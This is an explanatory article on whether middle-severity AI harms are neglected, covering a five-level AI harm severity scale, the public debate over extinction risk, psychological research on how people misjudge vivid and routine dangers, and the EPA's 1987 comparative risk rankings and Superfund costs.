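# Neglected middle-severity AI harms and the bias toward dramatic risk scenarios

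## What counts as a middle-severity AI harm

Middle-severity harms from artificial intelligence (AI) fall between everyday errors, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a train time that wastes a few minutes, and the catastrophes that much AI safety research plans for, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI. They include single failures that kill dozens of people or cost hundreds of millions of dollars, small injuries repeated across millions of users, and gradual damage that doesn't occur as a distinct event. Some researchers and commentators think that people and institutions neglect these harms because dramatic scenarios draw attention away from them. Others think that unprecedented catastrophes are more neglected and should come first.

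In risk analysis, severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. Frequency is how often the outcome happens; for something that has never happened, analysts use a probability instead. Risk combines the two, usually as expected harm, which analysts calculate by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding up the results.

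Suppose a city runs two AI systems. One controls the water supply and has a one in a thousand chance each year of a failure that would kill 2,000 people. The other dispatches ambulances, and its mistakes kill about 20 people a year, one at a time. The water failure would be far more severe, but its expected harm is 2 deaths a year, a tenth of the ambulance system's. This ranking depends on the one in a thousand figure. At one in a hundred, the two systems have equal expected harm, and at one in twenty, the water system's is five times greater. The city can count ambulance deaths from its records, but it can only estimate the chance of a disaster it has never had. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over estimates of that kind.

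### The five-level severity scale

Several recent efforts to measure AI harm share one severity scale, which researchers developed in stages. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supplied the categories. It separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually nobody can observe directly. The 346 deaths in the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which Hoffmann and Frase count as involving an algorithmic system, are tangible harm. Some cases involve both types. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, which drove households into debt (tangible) and singled out immigrants (intangible). Hoffmann and Frase left the severity and spread of harms to later work.

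*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a severity scale with measurable criteria for ten categories of harm, which are based on CSET's. Mylius used it to rate reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm or nearly did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) adapted the scale for a survey of 272 AI experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among the scale's five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. The scale defines the levels for deaths and money as follows.

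| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion and above |

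The "severe" level runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, a ten-thousandfold range, but its money column covers only a hundredfold range, from $100 million to $10 billion. This works out to $1 million per death at the bottom of the level and $10,000 per death at the top. Mylius claims no equivalence between levels in different categories, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not match. The mismatch still matters for the survey because MIT FutureTech, the research group behind it, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. An expert who thought mainly about money and one who thought mainly about deaths could give the same future different ratings.

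The scale also has a gap between its top two levels, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues explain that "catastrophic" began at $10 billion in the draft, but some risks already do more damage than that every year (they cite an estimate of the global cost of cybercrime), and work on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or higher. They therefore raised the minimum for "catastrophic" but left the maximum for "severe" unchanged. The change was reasonable, because a scale that counts ordinary crime as a catastrophe would be little use for telling risks apart. It also shows that the yearly total of a routine harm can exceed a threshold that analysts set with disasters in mind.

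Averaging the levels creates a subtler problem, because a middling score can hide an expected loss that comes almost entirely from the most extreme outcome. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent minor, 30 percent substantial, 15 percent severe and 5 percent catastrophic. Its average score is 2.55, about midway between minor and substantial. With each level at its lowest dollar value, the 5 percent chance of catastrophe contributes $5 billion to the expected loss, the 15 percent chance of severe harm contributes $15 million, and the other levels together contribute about $300,000. Even with the four lower levels at their highest values and catastrophe still at its lowest, catastrophe accounts for more than three quarters of the total. This supports putting catastrophe first, provided that the 5 percent estimate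 is anywhere near right.

### A narrower middle

Middle-severity harm here means harm from about one death or $1 million up to a few thousand deaths or several billion dollars, whether in one event or cumulatively. The lower bound matches the floor of the survey's "substantial" level, and the upper bound falls within "severe", well below a million deaths. The survey puts an air crash with 346 victims and an attack with 900,000 at the same level. Accident investigators, courts, insurers and safety regulators have long experience with such crashes. The attack would be a catastrophe in any ordinary sense, and people who plan for AI catastrophes already plan for attacks of that kind. Counting it as middle-severity would make middle-severity harms seem less neglected than they are.

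There is no agreed upper limit for middle-severity harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, defines "catastrophic" risks as those that affect roughly 10 percent of the world's population, or some 800 million people. The next category down is "individual and local" risks, such as a car crash or a regional power cut. One of the chapter's examples of a catastrophic risk, a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, fits this definition poorly because very few nations hold a tenth of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting study used a threshold of 800 million deaths for a catastrophe, while their own survey used 1 million. Laws and company safety rules use other thresholds. Any claim about whether middle-severity harms are neglected needs to state the upper limit it uses, because changing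 the limit can change the answer.

### Events, accumulations and trends

Harms of the same total size can reach people in very different ways. A medium-sized event is a single identifiable failure. For example, a hospital chain might update its drug-dosing software, and 40 patients might die of overdoses before a pharmacist notices. Investigators would know where to start because the failure would have a date, a cause and a list of victims.

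Cumulative harm consists of many separate small harms with a large total. For example, if a tax assistant with 50 million users misstates a rule to one user in a hundred, and those 500,000 people each overpay by $60, they lose $30 million in total. That loss is "substantial" on the five-level scale, but each person's loss is "negligible". Few people would hire a lawyer over $60, and the total harm is noticed only if somebody adds up the losses. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now applies the scale to the AI Incident Database in 13 categories, rates incidents individually. Its makers warn that it therefore does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

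The harm from a slow trend can't be measured by adding up separate injuries. For example, a country's young radiologists might read fewer scans unaided each year, and over fifteen years the share of tumors they can find without software might fall from 80 percent to 65. Patients would be harmed later, when the software is down or wrong, and to measure that harm a researcher would have to know how good those doctors would otherwise have become. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts find it easier to picture severity thresholds for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, which could distort the ratings of slow trends.

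Any of these kinds of harm can be acute, striking within hours or days, or chronic, continuing for months or years. They can also be concentrated on a few people who know that something has hurt them, or diffuse, spread so thinly that few victims can identify the cause. The dosing failure is acute and concentrated, and the loss of diagnostic skill is chronic and diffuse. A payment outage that delays 20 million people by an hour each is acute and diffuse, and scheduling software that wears out the same 300 warehouse workers year after year does chronic, concentrated harm. Chronic harm can also grow beyond the middle range. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how AI disruptions could accumulate until a modest shock brings down a weakened society.

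### The dispute since 2023

The public argument took shape around a one-sentence statement published on May 30, 2023, by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also called it crucial to address the harms AI already causes. In February 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued that wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination and wage theft are the real threat and that talk of extinction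 misdirects regulators. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that extreme risks are possible but argued that more urgent harms should come first while research resources are short. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. On November 2, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios that people should obviously worry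 about the apocalypse but that existential risk "is stealing all the attention" from jobs, schools and much else (Mills, 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*).

Most of this is an argument about present versus future harms, which is a different distinction from middle versus extreme severity. Hanna and Bender's examples are largely harms that add up case by case, and Mollick's are closer to slow trends. A medium-sized event that has not happened yet, like the dosing failure, is neither a present harm nor an existential one, so people arguing in these terms can easily overlook it.

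### Too little attention, or the wrong priorities?

Complaints like Mollick's combine two claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that middle-severity harms get too little attention for the damage they do. Researchers can test this by comparing a measure of attention with a measure of harm. For example, *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with expert severity ratings and finds no relationship. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer a different kind of evidence in *What Is AI Safety?*. They note that many AI safety researchers, if asked, would define their field as preventing harm from AI, but that in practice the field often treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal and catastrophic risks from future systems as its proper subject.

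The normative claim, that priorities should therefore change, needs further support, because a harm is strictly neglected only if it receives less attention or effort than its size *and the chance of reducing it* would justify. Suppose the city with the two AI systems spends its whole safety budget on the water supply. The descriptive claim is then true, since ambulance dispatch has ten times the expected deaths and gets nothing. Now suppose the next $1 million could either halve the chance of a water failure, saving one expected life a year, or improve dispatch enough to save half a life. The money should still go to the water supply. If the same sum would save five lives when spent on dispatch, it should go there instead. The two cases differ only in tractability, meaning how much harm a given effort removes, and not in the size of either problem.

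Simple rules of thumb leave this out. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organizations to rank risks by expected harm (impact weighted by likelihood) and to allocate effort in proportion. That rule would send ten elevenths of the city's budget to the ambulances, regardless of what the money could achieve there. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the more demanding request that people judge every effort to reduce AI harm on its merits, without first sorting it into catastrophic or social. This would allow work on middle-severity harms to be considered, but would not guarantee it any particular share of the effort.

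There is also a reason to give extreme harms more weight than their expected deaths suggest. Grey and Segerie observe that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterward, so some researchers favor preventing improbable, extreme outcomes alongside addressing current harms. This argument is strong for extinction but much weaker for the water failure, because the city would rebuild and change its rules. How much effort it should shift away from middle-severity harms again depends on whether that effort would work. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how easy each risk would be to reduce, and they acknowledge that a moderate risk that is very easy to fix may call for a different response from a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce.

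## How people judge vivid dangers and routine ones

The claim that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from ordinary AI harms depends on an assumption about how people judge danger. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, mostly for hazards such as disease, tornadoes and nuclear power. Their experiments suggest several mechanisms, some of which draw attention toward catastrophes and others away from them.

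### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Probability Neglect*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), describes one of the studies that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used to establish it. They showed people lists of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names. People chose whichever sex had the more famous names on the list. The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when fame, drama or recency makes something memorable.

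In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea on 41 causes of death. They gave 111 students and 77 League of Women Voters members in Oregon 106 pairs of these causes and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. Participants usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they got some pairs badly wrong. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most of the students chose tornadoes.

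In a later experiment, the researchers told 40 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate deaths from the other causes. Some of the results follow.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
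| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students made two errors in these estimates. First, they guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic. They even put homicide at less than half its true figure. The second error, a bias toward dramatic causes, appears only when we compare causes of similar frequency. Emphysema killed more people than homicide, but the students guessed nearly three times as many homicides. They also guessed high for floods, tornadoes and fires, and low for asthma, diabetes and tuberculosis, relative to other causes of similar frequency. Only the second error supports the idea that vivid dangers draw attention away from dull ones, because the first would lead people to underestimate any common harm, even a vivid one.

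Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that memorable and heavily publicized deaths distort judgment and asked them to resist the effect, but these students did no better than students who got no warning. In a final attempt to improve accuracy, the researchers showed students earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked for better ones. Students who also received the warning moved closer to the truth 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for those who didn't.

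### What the news covers

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible for people misjudging how common different causes of death are. They went through 184 days of the local paper from 1975 and found that it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave homicides 15 times the space, although suicide was the more common cause of death. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Students tended to overestimate the causes that appeared often in the paper, relative to how common those causes actually were.

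*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) found a similar imbalance in national news. It took 15 causes that accounted for 76 percent of American deaths in 2023 and counted the articles that mentioned each one in the New York Times, in the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths from these causes but received 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Coverage differed far less among the three outlets than it did from the death records.

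The terrorism ratio is less informative than it looks because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year, so almost any coverage would produce an enormous ratio. An article can also mention terrorism without reporting an American death. The heart disease and cancer figures are harder to dismiss. Our World in Data's explanation is that about 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same every day. A harm that recurs at a steady rate makes a poor news story however large it is, and much of the cumulative harm from AI is like this.

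It is less certain that news coverage causes these errors. Our World in Data cites a 2024 survey in which 33 percent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely did. But frightened people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous neighborhoods have reason both to follow it and to worry. Some recent psychological research suggests that people judge how common a risk is more from what has happened to friends and relatives than from the media. If so, people should notice a harm that affects many of them more easily than the news alone would suggest, provided that the victims know what happened to them, which victims of diffuse harm usually don't.

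### Dread

People who call something risky may have more in mind than how often it kills. From the late 1970s Paul Slovic, one of Lichtenstein's coauthors, ran surveys in which people rated hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is delayed and how many people a single accident could kill. *Perception of risk* (1987) summarizes this work and describes the largest survey, which covered 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Slovic and his coworkers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, and found that two factors accounted for most of the pattern. The first, dread, combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unknown risk, combines newness with effects that are delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists.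 Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and bicycles scored low on both.

The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier the public judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. Of 30 activities and technologies, students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The public was worried about what one nuclear disaster could do, and gave low figures when researchers asked how many people nuclear power killed in an ordinary year.

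Slovic also noticed that the alarm after an accident depends on what people infer from it. A train wreck that kills dozens can cause little alarm because people believe they understand trains, while a minor reactor accident can cause far more if people take it as a sign that the experts have lost control. The number of deaths in an early accident with a new technology may therefore be a poor predictor of the public reaction.

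### Neglecting probability

Sunstein uses "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. Some of his main evidence comes from an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. To avoid the loss, the typical participant would pay $1 if the chance was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid the shock, the typical participant would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent, an increase of less than half even though the shock was 99 times as likely.

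*The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar experiment by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, which was one in 100,000 for some students and one in a million for others. Students who read an unemotional description of the cancer would pay more to remove the larger risk, but those who read a graphic description would pay about the same for either.

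In the earlier example of a city with two AI systems, the ranking of the water supply against the ambulances depended on whether the chance of a disaster was one in a thousand or one in twenty. A frightening enough description of the disaster could make that difference hard to feel. Given the graphic description, the students still cared about small risks, but they treated a tiny risk much like a larger one. This effect would distort priorities most where the catastrophe is very unlikely, and much less where its probability is substantial.

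### Large numbers of victims

People's concern also fails to keep pace with the number of lives at stake. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this psychophysical numbing, comparing it to the way a candle is obvious in a dark room but hardly noticeable in a bright one. In their first two studies, participants thought that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer people were at risk overall. In the third, participants said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a set amount of funding. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Because the funding was the same, someone judging by the number of lives saved would have given the same answer for both diseases.

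People will go to great lengths to rescue one person whose plight they know, but do little for the same person as one of many. Mother Teresa's remark "If I look at the mass I will never act" is the starting point of *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006).

Complaints about dramatic AI scenarios often leave out numbing, which doesn't fit them well. Numbing should weaken concern for half a million taxpayers whom a faulty assistant has each cost $60, but also for eight billion deaths. If people felt the full difference between a thousand deaths and the end of humanity, they might worry about extinction more than they do now. Numbing shifts concern toward small, concentrated harms with identifiable victims, such as one teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot.

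### The pull of detail

A story with more detail often seems more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this finding of Tversky and Kahneman's to forecasts of catastrophe in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). In their best-known experiment, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and ranked statements about her by probability. Eighty-nine percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

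Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent, even though the first question covered every cause of a suspension, including an invasion. The mention of an invasion gave the second group a reason why relations might break down, which the first group had to think of for themselves.

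People can make the same error when they judge a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a story needs a criminal group to steal a model, use it to design a pathogen and release the pathogen undetected, and each step has a 30 percent chance if the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole story has a chance of under 3 percent, even though no single step sounds far-fetched. Yudkowsky quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot" attacks and neglected emergency services that could have responded to any disaster.

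People overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, but they underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the probability of at least one is 52 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that doubting each particular story of human extinction can leave people with too low an estimate of the total risk, because extinction could come about in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of. The same reasoning applies to medium-sized failures. A hospital can fail through its dosing software, its patient records or its power supply, and it is easy to underestimate the combined chance of such routine failures.

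### Catastrophes nobody remembers

If people judge danger by the examples they can recall, they are likely to neglect events that have never happened. Jonathan Wiener (2016) builds on this point in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, arguing that societies mismanage rare global catastrophes because they have no experience of them to learn from. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that problem.

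Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. The "unavailability heuristic" is the tendency to overlook a danger because no example of it comes to mind. "Mass numbing" is the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. "Underdeterrence" is the weak effect that the threat of a lawsuit or fine has on those who might cause a catastrophe that would destroy both them and the courts. Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about unprecedented catastrophes, reversing the usual pattern for vivid and familiar hazards such as nuclear power, which worried the public more than the experts.

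Yudkowsky makes a similar case from research on floods. People on flood plains often refused flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidized it. A 1962 study he quotes found that they treated the worst flood they had recently seen as the upper limit of what to fear. Later researchers found that dams made floods rarer but made people feel so safe that they took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky concludes that people don't extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, and that they may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

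This is a plausible extension of the flood research, but the people on the flood plains had seen floods and misjudged how large they could get, whereas extinction is a different kind of event. Asteroid strikes offer a closer test, because scientists can estimate their frequency from physical evidence even though nobody remembers a large one. Berger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate that the yearly chance of an impact like the one that may have killed the dinosaurs is between one in 50 million and one in 100 million. If such an impact killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 to 160 deaths a year, close to the number that tornadoes killed each year in the United States in the 1970s. Berger and colleagues think that governments spent too little on the problem because people saw a minute probability and ignored the consequences. They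 call this "consequence neglect", the reverse of Sunstein's probability neglect. It isn't inevitable, though, since NASA changed an asteroid's path in a test in 2022.

These findings seem to contradict Lichtenstein's, because the Oregon students overestimated rare causes of death instead of ignoring them. One explanation may be that people exaggerate small risks when someone asks about them and ignore them otherwise. The students guessed too high after a researcher brought botulism to mind by asking how many people die of it. Homeowners get no such regular reminder of a flood larger than any on record.

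### What the two accounts imply together

In *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010) sort risks by whether they have happened before and whether people have them in mind.

| | Out of mind | In mind |
|---|---|---|
| Has never happened | Virgin risk | Contemplated risk |
| Has happened | Neglected risk | Experienced risk |

A "neglected" risk here is one that people have stopped thinking about, regardless of how much effort it deserves. The availability heuristic should make people worry too much about risks they have experienced, especially recent and dramatic ones, and too little about risks they aren't thinking about. Those include both routine harms and unprecedented catastrophes. People who want more attention for one often write as if the other had taken it, but both may be losing attention to events such as a recent plane crash.

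These biases also affect some middle-severity harms differently from others. Availability and dread lead people to overweight a medium-sized event with a date and a list of victims once it has happened, though they may hardly consider it before the first such event. Cumulative harms and slow trends never produce a single moment that would bring them to mind. The psychology therefore supports the claim that people neglect dispersed or gradual harms and failures of a kind they haven't yet seen, but not the broader claim that they neglect the middle of the severity scale.

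Experience with a risk can also keep people from noticing that it is slowly growing. Berger and colleagues report that people who have never thought about a risk tend to revise their estimate too far after it first occurs, while those who know it well tend to ignore new evidence. People in a town used to floods may not notice that new construction upstream has made them worse. Hospital staff who have dealt with occasional software errors for years could likewise miss a steady increase.

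### Are people being irrational?

Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk is broader than the experts' and in some ways better. People consider whether they chose the danger, whether they can control it, who benefits and whether the damage is permanent, none of which is captured by a count of expected deaths. Someone can know that nuclear power kills few people in most years and still want stricter rules for it without being wrong about the facts.

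This defense doesn't cover the Oregon experiments. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked how often people die of each cause and told participants to consider everyone in the United States, not themselves. Somebody who answers that accidents kill more people than strokes is wrong, whatever they value. The mistake is partly excusable. The economist Jahn Hakes describes reanalyses in which people's beliefs about causes of death depended strongly on how many years of life each cause takes and how relevant it is to their own age group. A 20-year-old has more reason to think about car crashes than about strokes. The habit is sensible, but it produces a wrong answer when the same person votes on a national health budget.

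Sunstein is more skeptical of the public's "richer rationality". He grants that ordinary people sometimes have good reason to care about values that experts disregard, but no such value explains why a 1 percent chance of a shock should be worth nearly as much to avoid as a 99 percent chance. One possible reply is that people were paying to be rid of the worry, which is much the same at either probability. Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm, even when excessive, and that a government should sometimes act to relieve it. But he would first try telling people the facts, which is usually cheaper than removing a tiny risk.

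Even where Slovic is right, some of the qualities that people reasonably dread also appear in harms short of catastrophe. Permanence and the potential for mass death set extinction apart, but lack of control and unfairness are just as evident in the Dutch benefits scandal, where families had no say over the risk model that singled them out and gained nothing from it. Anyone who gives weight to control and fairness has a reason to care about some middle-severity harms beyond the money or lives lost.

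### Predicting reactions to a new technology

The studies are most useful for predicting how people react after an event. Sunstein notes that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. A first AI accident with many deaths would probably affect public concern in a similar way, and the effect would be larger if people took the accident as a sign that nobody understood the system. Steady losses spread over millions of users would probably not cause such a jump in concern.

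The experiments are much less helpful on AI catastrophes that haven't happened. Wiener and Yudkowsky would expect people to overlook such catastrophes because they have no memory of one. But the availability heuristic, as Lichtenstein and colleagues describe it, covers events that people can easily imagine as well as those they remember, and decades of films have made a machine revolt very easy to imagine. In the terms of Kousky and colleagues, AI takeover is now a contemplated risk for many people, while an asteroid strike or an engineered fungus that destroys the wheat crop may still be a virgin risk. The experiments don't establish whether a film makes an event seem more likely or makes it seem like fiction, so answering that question requires surveys of attitudes to AI.

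Most of the experiments recorded quick answers from individuals, often American students. Government agencies and companies have staff who can look up the figures and argue about them, although they also have to respond to a frightened public. Lichtenstein and colleagues could mark an answer about strokes as wrong because the United States records causes of death. No comparable record exists for the loss of control over an AI system. Calling the fear of it exaggerated, or the lack of fear complacent, therefore requires a separate argument about how likely it is, which research on bias can't supply.

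## How regulators have weighed accidents against chronic harm

Regulators could in principle correct the public's misjudgments of danger, because they employ experts and collect data. In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had about 75 of its senior managers and technical specialists compare the risks of the main environmental problems the agency might tackle. They concluded in *Unfinished Business* (1987) that the agency's priorities matched the risks poorly and followed public opinion more closely.

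### How the EPA ranked 31 problems

In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), Morgenstern, who directed the EPA office that published the study, described how the specialists worked. They divided the field into 31 problems, mostly following existing programs and laws. Over about nine months, four groups each ranked the problems by one kind of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" losses such as poor visibility and damaged buildings. They didn't combine the four rankings because they had no agreed way to weigh a fish kill against a case of cancer. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They deliberately ignored how easy each risk would be to reduce, whether people had accepted it voluntarily, and what society gained from the activity behind it.

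The specialists had to rely on judgment more than they had expected. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, and those 30 alone posed a moderately high health risk. They had almost no data on hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals. They had to guess whether the 30 were a small part of a huge problem or the worst pollutants, which the EPA had chosen to study first.

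No problem ranked high on all four kinds of risk. The table shows some of the rankings alongside national opinion poll results and Morgenstern's description of the EPA's effort.

| Problem | Specialists' ranking | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
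| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | High | High | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Spending followed a similar pattern. *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, includes EPA forecasts of what companies and governments would spend to comply with environmental laws. The EPA expected the yearly cost of Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, to rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000. It expected pesticide control, which dealt with some of the highest-ranked risks, to cost $1.6 billion that year.

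The table doesn't show that dramatic accidents distract regulators from chronic harm, though people often cite this case as proof that they do. Chemical accidents worried the public a great deal but got little effort from the EPA. Waste sites mostly threaten people through years of exposure, as does radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Regulators probably treated the two differently partly because a leaking dump has an owner to blame and neighbors who can organize, while radon comes from the soil and affects scattered households that may not know they have it.

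The neglected problems also included global warming and the thinning of the ozone layer, which were unprecedented global dangers in 1987. The EPA was therefore underweighting both familiar, dispersed harms and possible catastrophes that nobody had experienced, the two groups that the psychology of availability would lead people to overlook.

### What the science board changed

In 1989 the new EPA administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the rankings. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers reviewed them for the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). The committee praised the project but had less confidence in its results than its participants did. The health specialists doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with such poor data on exposure and toxicity. They named only four areas where the evidence for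 a relatively high risk was firmer: outdoor air pollution, indoor pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, and pollutants in drinking water.

The board also objected that the list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, their sources and the people exposed to them. The list left out the loss of natural habitat, which the board rated among the most serious ecological risks. Still, the board agreed that there had been "little correlation" between the EPA's spending and the risks. Its review supports the claim that the EPA neglected indoor pollution and workers better than the claim that it did too much about waste sites. The health specialists left waste sites off the short list of risks for which they had good evidence, but they didn't call the sites safe.

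On one point the board went beyond counting present harm. It argued that some dangers, such as climate change and ozone depletion, are so widespread and would take so long to undo that governments should act on incomplete evidence, as a form of insurance. The same argument could also support putting unprecedented AI catastrophes first, though the board applied it to processes that scientists could already measure.

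### The price of preventing cancer at waste sites

In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) estimated how much the EPA was overspending on hazardous waste, if at all, which the 1987 rankings had not done. For 150 sites where the EPA had chosen a cleanup plan in 1991 or 1992, they estimated how many cancers each site would cause over 30 years if nobody cleaned it up. They combined the EPA's measurements of chemicals with data on groundwater use, the spread of contamination and the number of people nearby.

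The total was 731 cancers, 652 of them from a single site in Sunnyvale, California, contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. At the median site, cleanup would prevent 0.017 cancers, and the median cost of preventing one cancer was $384 million. By comparison, Viscusi and Hamilton valued a life at $5 million, based on studies of wages. If workers each want an extra $500 a year to accept an added one in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $5 million for one expected death.

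The median makes the whole program look worse than it was. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* divides the total cost of $2.2 billion by the 731 cancers prevented and gets an average of only $3 million each. But that average depends heavily on Sunnyvale, without which the other sites would cost roughly $27 million per cancer prevented. Five of the more expensive cleanups, which together cost $72 million, would prevent 704 of the 731 cancers, and the remaining 97 percent of the money would prevent the other 27.

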